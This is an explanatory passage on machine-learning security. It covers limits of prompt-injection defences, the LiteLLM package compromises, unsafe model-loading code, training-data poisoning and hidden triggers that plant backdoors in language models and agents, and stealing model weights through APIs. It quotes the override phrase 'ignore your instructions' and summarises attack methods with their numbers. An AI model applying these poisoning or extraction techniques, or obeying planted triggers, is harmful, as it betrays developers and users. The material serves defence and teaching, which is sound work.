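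Escaping works for SQL because SQL has fixed rules about which characters end a piece of data. A language model has no equivalent rule, and any ordinary sentence in a document might influence what it does next, as with the hidden line in David C's CV example. Filtering out phrases such as "ignore your instructions" still leaves many other wordings, translations and indirect requests. Labels around untrusted text and special training can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat the text only as data. The program around the model therefore has to limit the damage. Developers can test this by assuming that an attacker wrote the model's entire output and asking what would happen. If the model reads letters from strangers, it shouldn't also be able to send money or read secrets without a separate check that the letters can't influence.

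### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

A team that writes its own code well can still install malware through a third-party package. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects programs to more than 100 language models, so it often runs where valuable access keys are stored. People normally install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, 15 to 20 million times a week.

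Attackers first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build system then downloaded and ran the compromised tool. According to Trend Micro, the security company CrowdStrike found that the real scan still ran and produced normal output, so nobody would have seen anything wrong.

LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identified three contributing factors (conditions that made the failure possible or likelier):

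- The build system had not fixed which version of Trivy to use.
- All of its steps ran in a shared environment, so the scanner could reach credentials meant for other steps.
- Those credentials included long-lived keys for publishing new releases.

On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The earlier version ran its malware only when a program imported the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 was worse because installing it was enough, as Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. That version included a `.pth` file, which Python can run automatically whenever it starts.

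The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

A bug in the malware in litellm version 1.82.8 helped to expose it. FutureSearch (2026), an AI company, found this version on a computer where a plugin for Cursor, an AI coding tool, had installed it indirectly. Each Python process the malware started triggered the same `.pth` file and started another, until the machine crashed. The plugin had downloaded the latest version of a package, and FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* notes that the attack involved no prompt injection.

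Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download count better, because at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 installations of all versions combined. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations fetched whatever version was latest. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the software with everything it needs, were safe because the image specified exact versions.

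The AI recruiting company Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, but the total number of victims is uncertain. In August, SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported an estimate from the security company CloudSEK, which warned that the figure described exposure rather than proven theft. Two days later, SecurityWeek (2026) reported that over 95% of those organisations had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared, and attributed the exposure to Trivy. Later that month, Australian police charged two men whom they allege belonged to TeamPCP, the group blamed for the attacks (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*).

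LiteLLM replaced its credentials and rebuilt its release system. It began building releases in isolated environments and signing its Docker images, and planned to use short-lived publishing credentials. On 21 October, attackers compromised the new system. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its pipeline had built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for remote control. A valid signature could not protect users, because it showed only that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

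PyPI recommends two defences for people who install packages. The first is a *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, so the installer rejects any other file. (The common command `pip freeze` does not produce such a file, because it records only names and versions.) The second is a *cooldown*, which makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. A cooldown of that length would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages in March and October, since LiteLLM or PyPI removed them within a day.

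A cooldown can also delay an urgent security fix, so a team needs a way to make exceptions. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that GitHub added a three-day cooldown to Dependabot, its automatic updating tool, in July 2026. According to PyPI, Dependabot skips cooldowns for security updates by default.

Using fewer packages also helps. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacted Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package.

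### Faults in AI-written code

AI tools now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories, but most published measurements of security faults in such code are of older models. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot on 89 programming tasks in which a security mistake was possible, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), from the security company Veracode, tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found a security flaw in 45% of the results.

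Both studies used tasks where an insecure solution was readily available, so neither percentage is the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. The models have also improved greatly since then, and a coding agent can now run tests and correct its work before anyone sees it. The figures are useful mainly as a warning that working code can still be insecure.

AI tools can also suggest packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open models didn't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it. A lock file helps only if somebody checks each new package before adding it.

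A coding agent also needs limited permissions. If it can install packages on a machine that holds publishing keys, one bad suggestion could repeat the first stage of the LiteLLM attack.

### Ten lines that load a model

A programmer at the fraud firm, or an AI tool, might write this function to download and load the latest classifier:

```python
def load_model(name):
    path = "/tmp/" + name + ".pt"
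    url = "https://models.example/" + name + ".pt"
    os.system("curl -k -o " + path + " " + url)
    try:
        model = torch.load(path, weights_only=False)
    except Exception:
        model = FraudModel()
    model.eval()
    return model
```

It works with an ordinary file, but it has at least six faults:

- The fourth line puts `name` into a shell command, so anyone who controls the name may be able to run other commands.
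- The `-k` option turns off the check that the program has reached the real server.
- Other accounts on the machine may be able to tamper with a file at a predictable location in `/tmp`.
- Nothing checks that the file is the one the firm approved.
- `weights_only=False` lets a pickle file run code.
- If loading fails, the function silently returns a new, untrained classifier. The firm would then send shops meaningless scores, and the logs might show no error.

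In the corrected version, a separate release step downloads the file and puts it in a folder that the serving program can read but not change. The loading function uses safetensors and a list of approved hashes:

```python
def load_model(name):
    expected = APPROVED_HASHES[name]
    path = MODEL_DIR / f"{name}.safetensors"
    data = path.read_bytes()
    if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != expected:
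        raise ValueError("Model file does not match approved hash")
    model = FraudModel()
    weights = safetensors.torch.load(data)
    model.load_state_dict(weights, strict=True)
    model.eval()
    return model
```

An unknown name now stops the function on its first line, before it opens any file. The function reads the file once and loads the same bytes that it checked, so replacing the file after the check has no effect on what is loaded. `strict=True` makes loading fail if any weights are missing or unexpected. The function doesn't catch these errors, so the serving program can either abort startup or keep using the previous model.

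The hash shows that the file is the one the firm approved, but not that the firm trained it on trustworthy data. An attacker who could change both the list of hashes and the folder could substitute another model, so the firm should keep the list with its source code and require a second person to approve every change.

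## How can training data carry an attack, and what should pipeline code check?

Bad data can harm the fraud firm's system in two ways, and each needs its own checks. A data file can carry an attack on the program that reads it, or the program can read the file correctly but train a bad model on its contents.

### Files that attack the program reading them

Suppose the shops send their monthly reports as zip archives. The sender chooses the name stored for each file in an archive. If one of the names is `../../models/classifier.safetensors`, an unpacking program that doesn't check paths follows the two `..` steps out of the upload folder and overwrites the firm's classifier. The program should work out where each file would be written and refuse any that would fall outside the folder. It should also refuse symbolic links, which are entries that point to another location on the disk.

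An uploaded archive can also fill the disk when it is unpacked. Zip compression can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB upload may expand to 10 GB. The program should count bytes as it unpacks and stop at a limit, since the size stated in the archive may be false.

An attacker can also target the parser, the code that turns a file into usable data. XML lets a file define abbreviations in terms of other abbreviations. With nine levels of ten copies each, a file of less than a kilobyte can expand one word into a billion copies. Some XML parsers also open other files that the document names. Programmers can turn both features off, or ask for a simpler format such as CSV.

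Some public datasets come with a Python script that downloads and arranges the data. Running that script gives its publisher as much control as running the code that comes with a model, and loading a pickled dataset is as dangerous as loading a pickled model. A team that needs such a dataset can convert it to a table once, on an isolated machine without credentials, and keep only the table.

### What a poisoner may want

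These checks can't detect a false report in a well-formed file. Attackers who poison data may want to damage the model generally, cause a targeted error or plant a hidden trigger.

General damage makes a model worse at everything, as when a rival of the fraud firm submits reports with random labels. A targeted error is a wrong answer on particular inputs. The false \$680 report caused one by letting a \$250 payment through. A hidden trigger is a marker in an input that activates a backdoor.

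The amount of general damage depends on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They corrupted different shares of the training text and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. The relative increase over a clean model, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the corrupted share $\varepsilon$:

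$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The study proves that the exponent $a$ is generally 2 under smooth conditions, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a tenth of the poison would still do about a third of the damage. The study did not measure triggers.

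The calculation is different for triggers. Suppose the fraud firm starts using the delivery note attached to each payment, and scores each word by the share of past payments containing it that were labelled honest. To avoid extreme scores for rare words, it adds one imaginary honest payment and one fraudulent one to each word's count. A dishonest shop then reports 40 fraudulent payments as honest, all with "bluebird" in the note. Nobody else uses the word, so its score is 41/42, or 0.976. Payments without the word score as before, and the firm's usual accuracy tests show no change.

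If the firm adds a million genuine reports that don't contain "bluebird", the 40 false rows fall from 0.4% of a 10,000-row table to 0.004% of the larger one. The word still scores 0.976, because its score depends only on the rows that contain it.

### Why 250 documents can defeat a percentage limit

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in language models. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, each with a trigger phrase immediately followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

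A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Suppose a developer decides to tolerate untrusted text up to 0.001% of the training tokens:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
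| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,547 |

The limit would stop the attack on the smallest model but allow six times as many documents as the attacker needs for the largest. The 2-billion-weight model might not be safe either, since the minimum number of documents needed is somewhere between 100 and 250. A limit on the number of documents from any one untrusted source would not loosen as the dataset grew.

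The trigger in these 72 models only made them produce gibberish, not reveal secrets, write insecure code or help with harmful requests. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers worked, says the result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

The same researchers tested a more serious attack in *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

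*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), examined that question by pretraining models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then using only clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5%. General ability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

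The researchers then reduced the amount of poison for the rare string, with one training run at each level. The success rate fell from 20.0% in the comparison run, where poison made up 0.1% of the training data, to 0.8% at 0.01%. It was 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents), a slight rise that they attributed to noise. Even with ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the model rarely produced the command. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for such behaviour.

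False statements in training data can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. In one case from the study, cited in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, about a million tokens out of 100 billion, led to 4.8% more harmful content.

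Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. Together with its F1 score of 85.7%, this implies that about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The method needs a reliable database, which many subjects outside medicine lack.

### How poisoned data gets in

**Expired domains.** Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. If a listed domain expires, someone else can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that \$60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each a list of hundreds of millions of images. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets,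 served no images, and logged who requested them. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To measure the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked in two datasets for signs that anyone had already done this and found none.

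**Timed edits.** Wikipedia's volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic copies of the site. A false edit made just before Wikipedia copies a page stays in that copy even after a volunteer corrects the live page. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records that well-timed changes could have reached 6.5% of English articles, though they expected account blocks and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below that.

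**Comments on web pages.** *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), followed simulated comments through a public data-cleaning pipeline. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of crawled pages, so getting 250 documents into a training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They tested one pipeline and posted nothing on real sites, some of which may block automated comments.

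Poisoned data can enter a training set and still have little effect on the finished model. When Graf and colleagues trained models on text favouring one brand over another, a 0.1% poison rate raised the preference for that brand by 19.0 percentage points in a model with 1.3 billion weights. Only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found, by contrast, that backdoors survived better in larger models. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning examples affect how a model answers ordinary questions but never include the backdoor's trigger.

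**Feedback and uploads.** Providers that let customers fine-tune a model accept training data from outsiders, as the fraud firm does with its shops' reports. Souly and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment through OpenAI's public service for GPT-3.5 Turbo and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. A poisoned upload normally changes only the customer's own version of the model, but it endangers other users if the provider reuses the data for general training.

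**Text from other models.** Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called *distillation*. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the written-out reasoning used to train reasoning models. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time when 2% of the examples were poisoned, and benchmark scores held steady.

Inspecting each training example may not reveal an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that were plain lists of integers. A second copy of the same model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the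 time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

They explain this with a simple regression. In the 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training on those lists alone can't determine which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. The effect also appeared in experiments without a teacher model, including one with mislabelled images of digits. A supplier's dataset could therefore pass a test on its own and still create a backdoor when a developer mixes it with clean data.

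### Checks before data reaches the training table

A pipeline should record a hash of each data file when someone approves the file, and stop if the hash later differs. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain and serves different images from it, because those images won't match the recorded hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, six datasets began publishing image hashes, but three released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, had none.

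Strict hash checks can throw away a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-save images, which changes the hash. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of these images, but an attacker can craft a different image that still matches.

A hash also can't detect data that was bad from the start, such as the false \$680 report.

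A signed manifest lists every file in a dataset with its hash, source, collection date and row count. The digital signature prevents someone who can replace a file from also changing its hash unnoticed, and the list reveals missing or extra files. An attacker who controls the signing system can still sign a bad manifest, as in LiteLLM's October compromise.

The source column is often the hardest to fill in. A web address identifies the site but not who wrote a comment on it, and old datasets may have been passed between several people or organizations without records. A team can leave out data whose source is marked "unknown", or accept it up to a fixed number of rows. A percentage would be a poor limit, for the reason shown in the table above.

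Quarantining new data for a while gives other people time to find faults in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 50% of bad Wikipedia edits would be caught within five minutes and 90% within a day. Subtle falsehoods and edits to rarely read pages could still get through.

A 60-day wait would give the owner of a stolen card time to dispute the \$680 payment, and the fraud firm would then have a bank's record that contradicts the shop's report. The wait is probably the firm's best defence, because it is the only check here that uses evidence from someone other than the shop. However, the classifier would learn about new kinds of fraud two months late, and some victims never notice the charge.

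**Write permissions.** Shops should be able to submit reports but not edit the training table. One program can check reports and add them to the table, while the training program has read-only access. A log that nobody can alter should record every change. These limits stop an outsider with a stolen shop key from rewriting old rows, and they make tampering by staff easier to trace. They don't stop false reports submitted through the proper route, and they may miss an employee who is allowed to add data and slowly adds bad samples. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis rather than an experiment, describes how one insider could add a few hundred such samples over weeks or months.

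### Checks on the rows themselves

**Caps on each source.** Suppose the firm has 10,000 genuine reports of honest payments averaging \$40, and its fraudulent payments still average \$400. A dishonest shop adds 500 false reports of honest payments, each for \$680. The average honest payment in the data rises to about \$70, and the halfway point, above which the classifier blocks payments, moves from \$220 to \$235. If the firm accepts at most 50 reports from each shop, the halfway point rises only to about \$222.

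A fraudster with ten shop accounts could still get all 500 reports in, so the firm also needs to check who is behind each account. Caps work poorly against triggers, since the "bluebird" attack needed only 40 rows. They also discard useful data from large, honest shops.

**Outlier checks.** The firm could have a person review any payment above \$100 that is reported as honest. Unreviewed false reports, however many, then couldn't raise the honest average above \$100. If the fraudulent average stays at \$400, the halfway point can't pass \$250, so the classifier would still block the \$250 payment. Reviewers would also have to check genuine purchases of expensive cameras, and a false report of \$90 would pass without review.

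The firm can also measure a shop's influence directly by training with and without its reports. In the original six-payment example, leaving out the false report moves the halfway point from \$300 back to \$220, an obvious change. This takes little compute for a small classifier, but retraining a large language model once for every source would take far too much.

**Duplicate checks.** Pipeline code should count a payment once, however many times a shop reports it. Looking for near-copies can also expose several accounts sending the same batch of false reports. Varied text is much harder to catch, and the duplicate filter Graf and colleagues tried did not change how many planted comments survived. A filter also has to be very good to stop an attacker who needs a fixed number of documents, because the attacker can plant extra. If the attacker plants 2,500 and the filter removes 90% of them,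 250 remain.

The firm's monthly job could combine several of these rules:

```python
def select_reports(reports, today):
    by_shop = defaultdict(dict)
    for r in reports:
        if (today - r.received).days < 60:
            continue                        # still in quarantine
        if r.label == "honest" and (r.disputed or r.amount > 100):
            if not r.approved_by_reviewer:
                continue                    # waiting for a person
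        by_shop[r.shop_id][r.payment_id] = r    # one row per payment

    rows = []
    for shop_reports in by_shop.values():
        candidates = list(shop_reports.values())
        rows += random.sample(candidates, min(50, len(candidates)))
    return rows
```

The function picks each shop's 50 rows at random so that a shop can't choose which of its reports the firm uses. It would still admit the 40 "bluebird" reports if the payments were under \$100 and no cardholder complained.

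### Trigger tests and saved copies

**Held-out trigger tests.** After training, the firm can take 100 known frauds that it kept out of the training data, add a word to their delivery notes, and see whether the scores fall. Testing every word in a 20,000-word vocabulary requires computing two million scores, which is practical for a small classifier. The test would find "bluebird" but miss a trigger made from a phrase, or from an unusual amount combined with a time of day.

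Nobody can search all of a language model's possible triggers this way, because there are about 140 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters alone. Guesses that are close to the trigger don't help much either, because Souly and colleagues found that models usually behaved normally when given a similar string. Testers can still try strings that appear unusually often in data from one source, and any triggers found in earlier investigations. They need to test the final model, trained on the full mixture of data, because of the effect that Clarke and colleagues found.

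Adding clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studied poisoning that survives checks on the data, found that mixing in clean examples could weaken the attack if the defender had enough trusted data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, however, clean data made the backdoor stronger. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works even if nobody knows the trigger.

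Before each training run, the pipeline should save a snapshot of the exact rows it selected, with their manifest and the version of the code that chose them. A list of web addresses or a database query isn't enough, because either may return different data next month. If a bank later shows that the \$680 report was false, the firm can use its snapshots to find every model trained on it, remove the row and retrain, although the snapshots won't detect the poisoning themselves. Investigators will also need them if they have to explain a failure.

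Snapshots of payment data are worth stealing, so the firm should encrypt them, restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them. That date should be late enough that the firm can still investigate an attack it discovers slowly. With a 60-day quarantine, a report received in January enters training in March at the earliest, and a firm that keeps snapshots for only 90 days could delete the evidence by the end of June.

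## How can a caller copy a model from the scores an API returns?

The shops that supply the fraud firm's training data also receive its scores. If the firm's model is simple, a shop can calculate the model's weights from those scores by choosing its queries carefully.

Suppose the firm adds a second classifier for payments that already look suspicious. It has two yes-or-no inputs: $x_1$ is 1 if the delivery address is new, and $x_2$ is 1 if the customer has bought from the shop before. The honest logit is always 0, and the fraud logit is

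$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$$

The API returns the probability of fraud, $p$, to three decimal places. A shop knows what the inputs mean and guesses that the model is a *logistic regression*, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds an offset and turns the total into a probability. It doesn't know the 2, the −1 or the 0.5, but three queries are enough to find them:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score returned | Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
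|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The log-odds equal the fraud logit, because the honest logit is 0. When both inputs are 0, only the offset remains, so the offset is 0.5. Switching on the first input adds 2 and switching on the second subtracts 1, so the weights are 2 and −1. (To three decimal places, the log-odds are 0.498, 2.498 and −0.498, so the second weight comes out as −0.996.) The shop can work out that a returning customer's payment to a new address scores 0.818 without paying for that query.

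### One query for each weight, plus one

A model this small has only four possible inputs, so the shop could simply have asked about all of them. With 40 yes-or-no inputs there would be about a trillion combinations, but 41 queries would still be enough. Each score gives one linear equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta$$

The unknowns are the $d$ weights and the offset $\beta$, so $d+1$ queries determine the model if none of the resulting equations follows from the others.

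Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on logistic models they had trained on a range of datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents. The cost of copying depends on the number of weights, not the amount of training data, so it can be far lower than the cost of training. Any customer who expects to make more than $d+1$ queries would save money by copying the model first.

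The equations stop being linear when a model has more than two classes or a hidden layer (a layer of calculations between the input and the output). An attacker can then train a copy by gradient descent, using the API's scores in place of the labels the owner trained on. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 weights this way. Their copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries, and on 99.96% after 11,125.

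Decision trees need a different method because their scores don't change smoothly. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, and every input that ends at the same *leaf* gets the same label and score. The score therefore roughly identifies the leaf. An attacker can change one value in the input at a time, see when the score changes, and so work out the tests. On BigML, a commercial prediction service, the researchers recovered a 26-leaf credit tree exactly in 1,150 queries. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits. They attacked only models in their own accounts, and they told the affected services in February 2016.

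### Why a gradient gives away more than a score

A shop may want to know why the firm blocked a payment. A common explanation is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its inputs, which indicates how much each input mattered.

For the two-input classifier, the gradient of the logit is (2, −1) whatever the payment, so a single explanation contains both weights. If the API returns the gradient of the probability instead, each entry is the weight multiplied by $p(1-p)$. When both inputs are 0, that factor is 0.622 × 0.378, or 0.235, and the gradient is (0.470, −0.235). Dividing by 0.235 gives 2 and −1, and the caller can calculate the offset from the score returned with the gradient. One query with a gradient therefore replaces three without, and the number of queries saved grows with the number of inputs. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues,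 2018) gives the example of a one-layer model that reads images of 784 pixels, where one query with a gradient replaces 784 without.

They also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Here is a network with two of them:

$$f(x) = 3\max(x_1 - x_2,\ 0) + 2\max(x_2,\ 0)$$

At the point (1, 2) the first unit is off, and the gradient is (0, 2). At (3, 2) both units are on, and the gradient is (3, −1). The difference between the gradients, (3, −3), is the first unit's contribution. An attacker can find every unit this way by moving along a line and narrowing down each place where the gradient jumps. The attacker then needs a few more outputs to work out on which side of its jump each unit is on.

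For a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden units, the method takes on the order of $h \log h$ gradient queries, regardless of $d$, if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). A caller who gets only scores needs roughly $d$ times as many queries, because each gradient contains $d$ numbers.

Milli and colleagues had no such guarantee for larger networks, so they trained copies to match both the outputs and the gradients. A copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. Returning a smoothed gradient, averaged over slightly altered versions of the image, made practically no difference. Gradients helped less with two bigger networks trained on colour photographs, cutting the number of queries about tenfold. The explanation service in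 these experiments was hypothetical.

An attacker who receives only outputs can still estimate gradients. In the network above, $f(3, 2)$ is 7 and $f(3.01, 2)$ is 7.03. The output rose by 0.03 when the first input rose by 0.01, so the first entry of the gradient is 3. Estimating the whole gradient takes $d+1$ queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that later researchers used this approach to recover deeper ReLU networks almost exactly from their outputs. The approach does not extend to large language models, which are far bigger, contain other kinds of layer and take whole tokens as input, which an attacker cannot change by small amounts.

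### How logits reveal the width of a language model

Carlini and colleagues started with the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, the *hidden vector*. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has far more rows than columns, because a vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while $h$ is usually a few thousand.

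Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The logits for prompt C are twice those for A plus those for B. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The *rank* of a collection of lists is the largest number of them you can choose so that none is a combination of the others chosen. Here the rank is 2, so the caller can work out the width of the hidden vector without seeing it.

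The caller can use the same lists to recover $W$ multiplied by some $h \times h$ matrix, but the logits in this attack do not determine which matrix. For example, if someone doubled the first column of $W$ and halved the first number in every hidden vector, no logit would change.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. The researchers therefore used *singular value decomposition*, which measures how much each new direction contributes to the data. The contributions are large up to the model's true width and then fall sharply. They tested the method on six open models with known widths, and its estimate was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

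### Getting the logits out of a real API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned every logit. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists what callers may be able to observe, including text, response times and the *log-probabilities* (logarithms of the softmax probabilities) of the most likely tokens. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens. Its *logit bias* option let callers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to make a word less likely.

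A caller could combine these two features to recover the logits of tokens outside the top five. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 4 and a rare token has a logit of −3, too low to appear in the top five. The caller adds a bias of 10 to the rare token, which raises its logit to 7, and the API now returns log-probabilities for both. The rare token's log-probability is 3 higher, because softmax preserves differences between logits. Subtracting the bias gives −7, the true gap. Repeating this for other tokens recovers every logit relative to the top one. Each query can cover four tokens, since the top token takes one of the five places.

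With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

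OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, compared it with the real weights, and then deleted the data.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under \$1,000, and saw the sharp fall between 4,600 and 4,650. They still estimated the width at 4,096, because model widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the count up. About 500 bad outputs would explain the difference. This is a reasonable guess, but less certain than the widths OpenAI confirmed.

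### How much does the last layer matter?

If gpt-3.5-turbo did have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 100,000, its last layer held about 410 million weights. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the model used around 7 billion weights at a time, which would make the last layer about 6% of them. Copying that layer alone isn't enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, but they thought the result mattered because no one had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed model of this kind.

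Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might want to leave the leak unfixed. Each model's logits lie in their own small region of the possible outputs, which serves as a signature. A customer could use it to detect that a provider had quietly changed the model, or that a company was selling an open model against the terms of its licence. They thought these benefits outweighed the harm. However, they also showed that the leak makes later attacks easier, because an attacker who has mapped the region needs only about 4,096 values from each new output to calculate the other 96,000.

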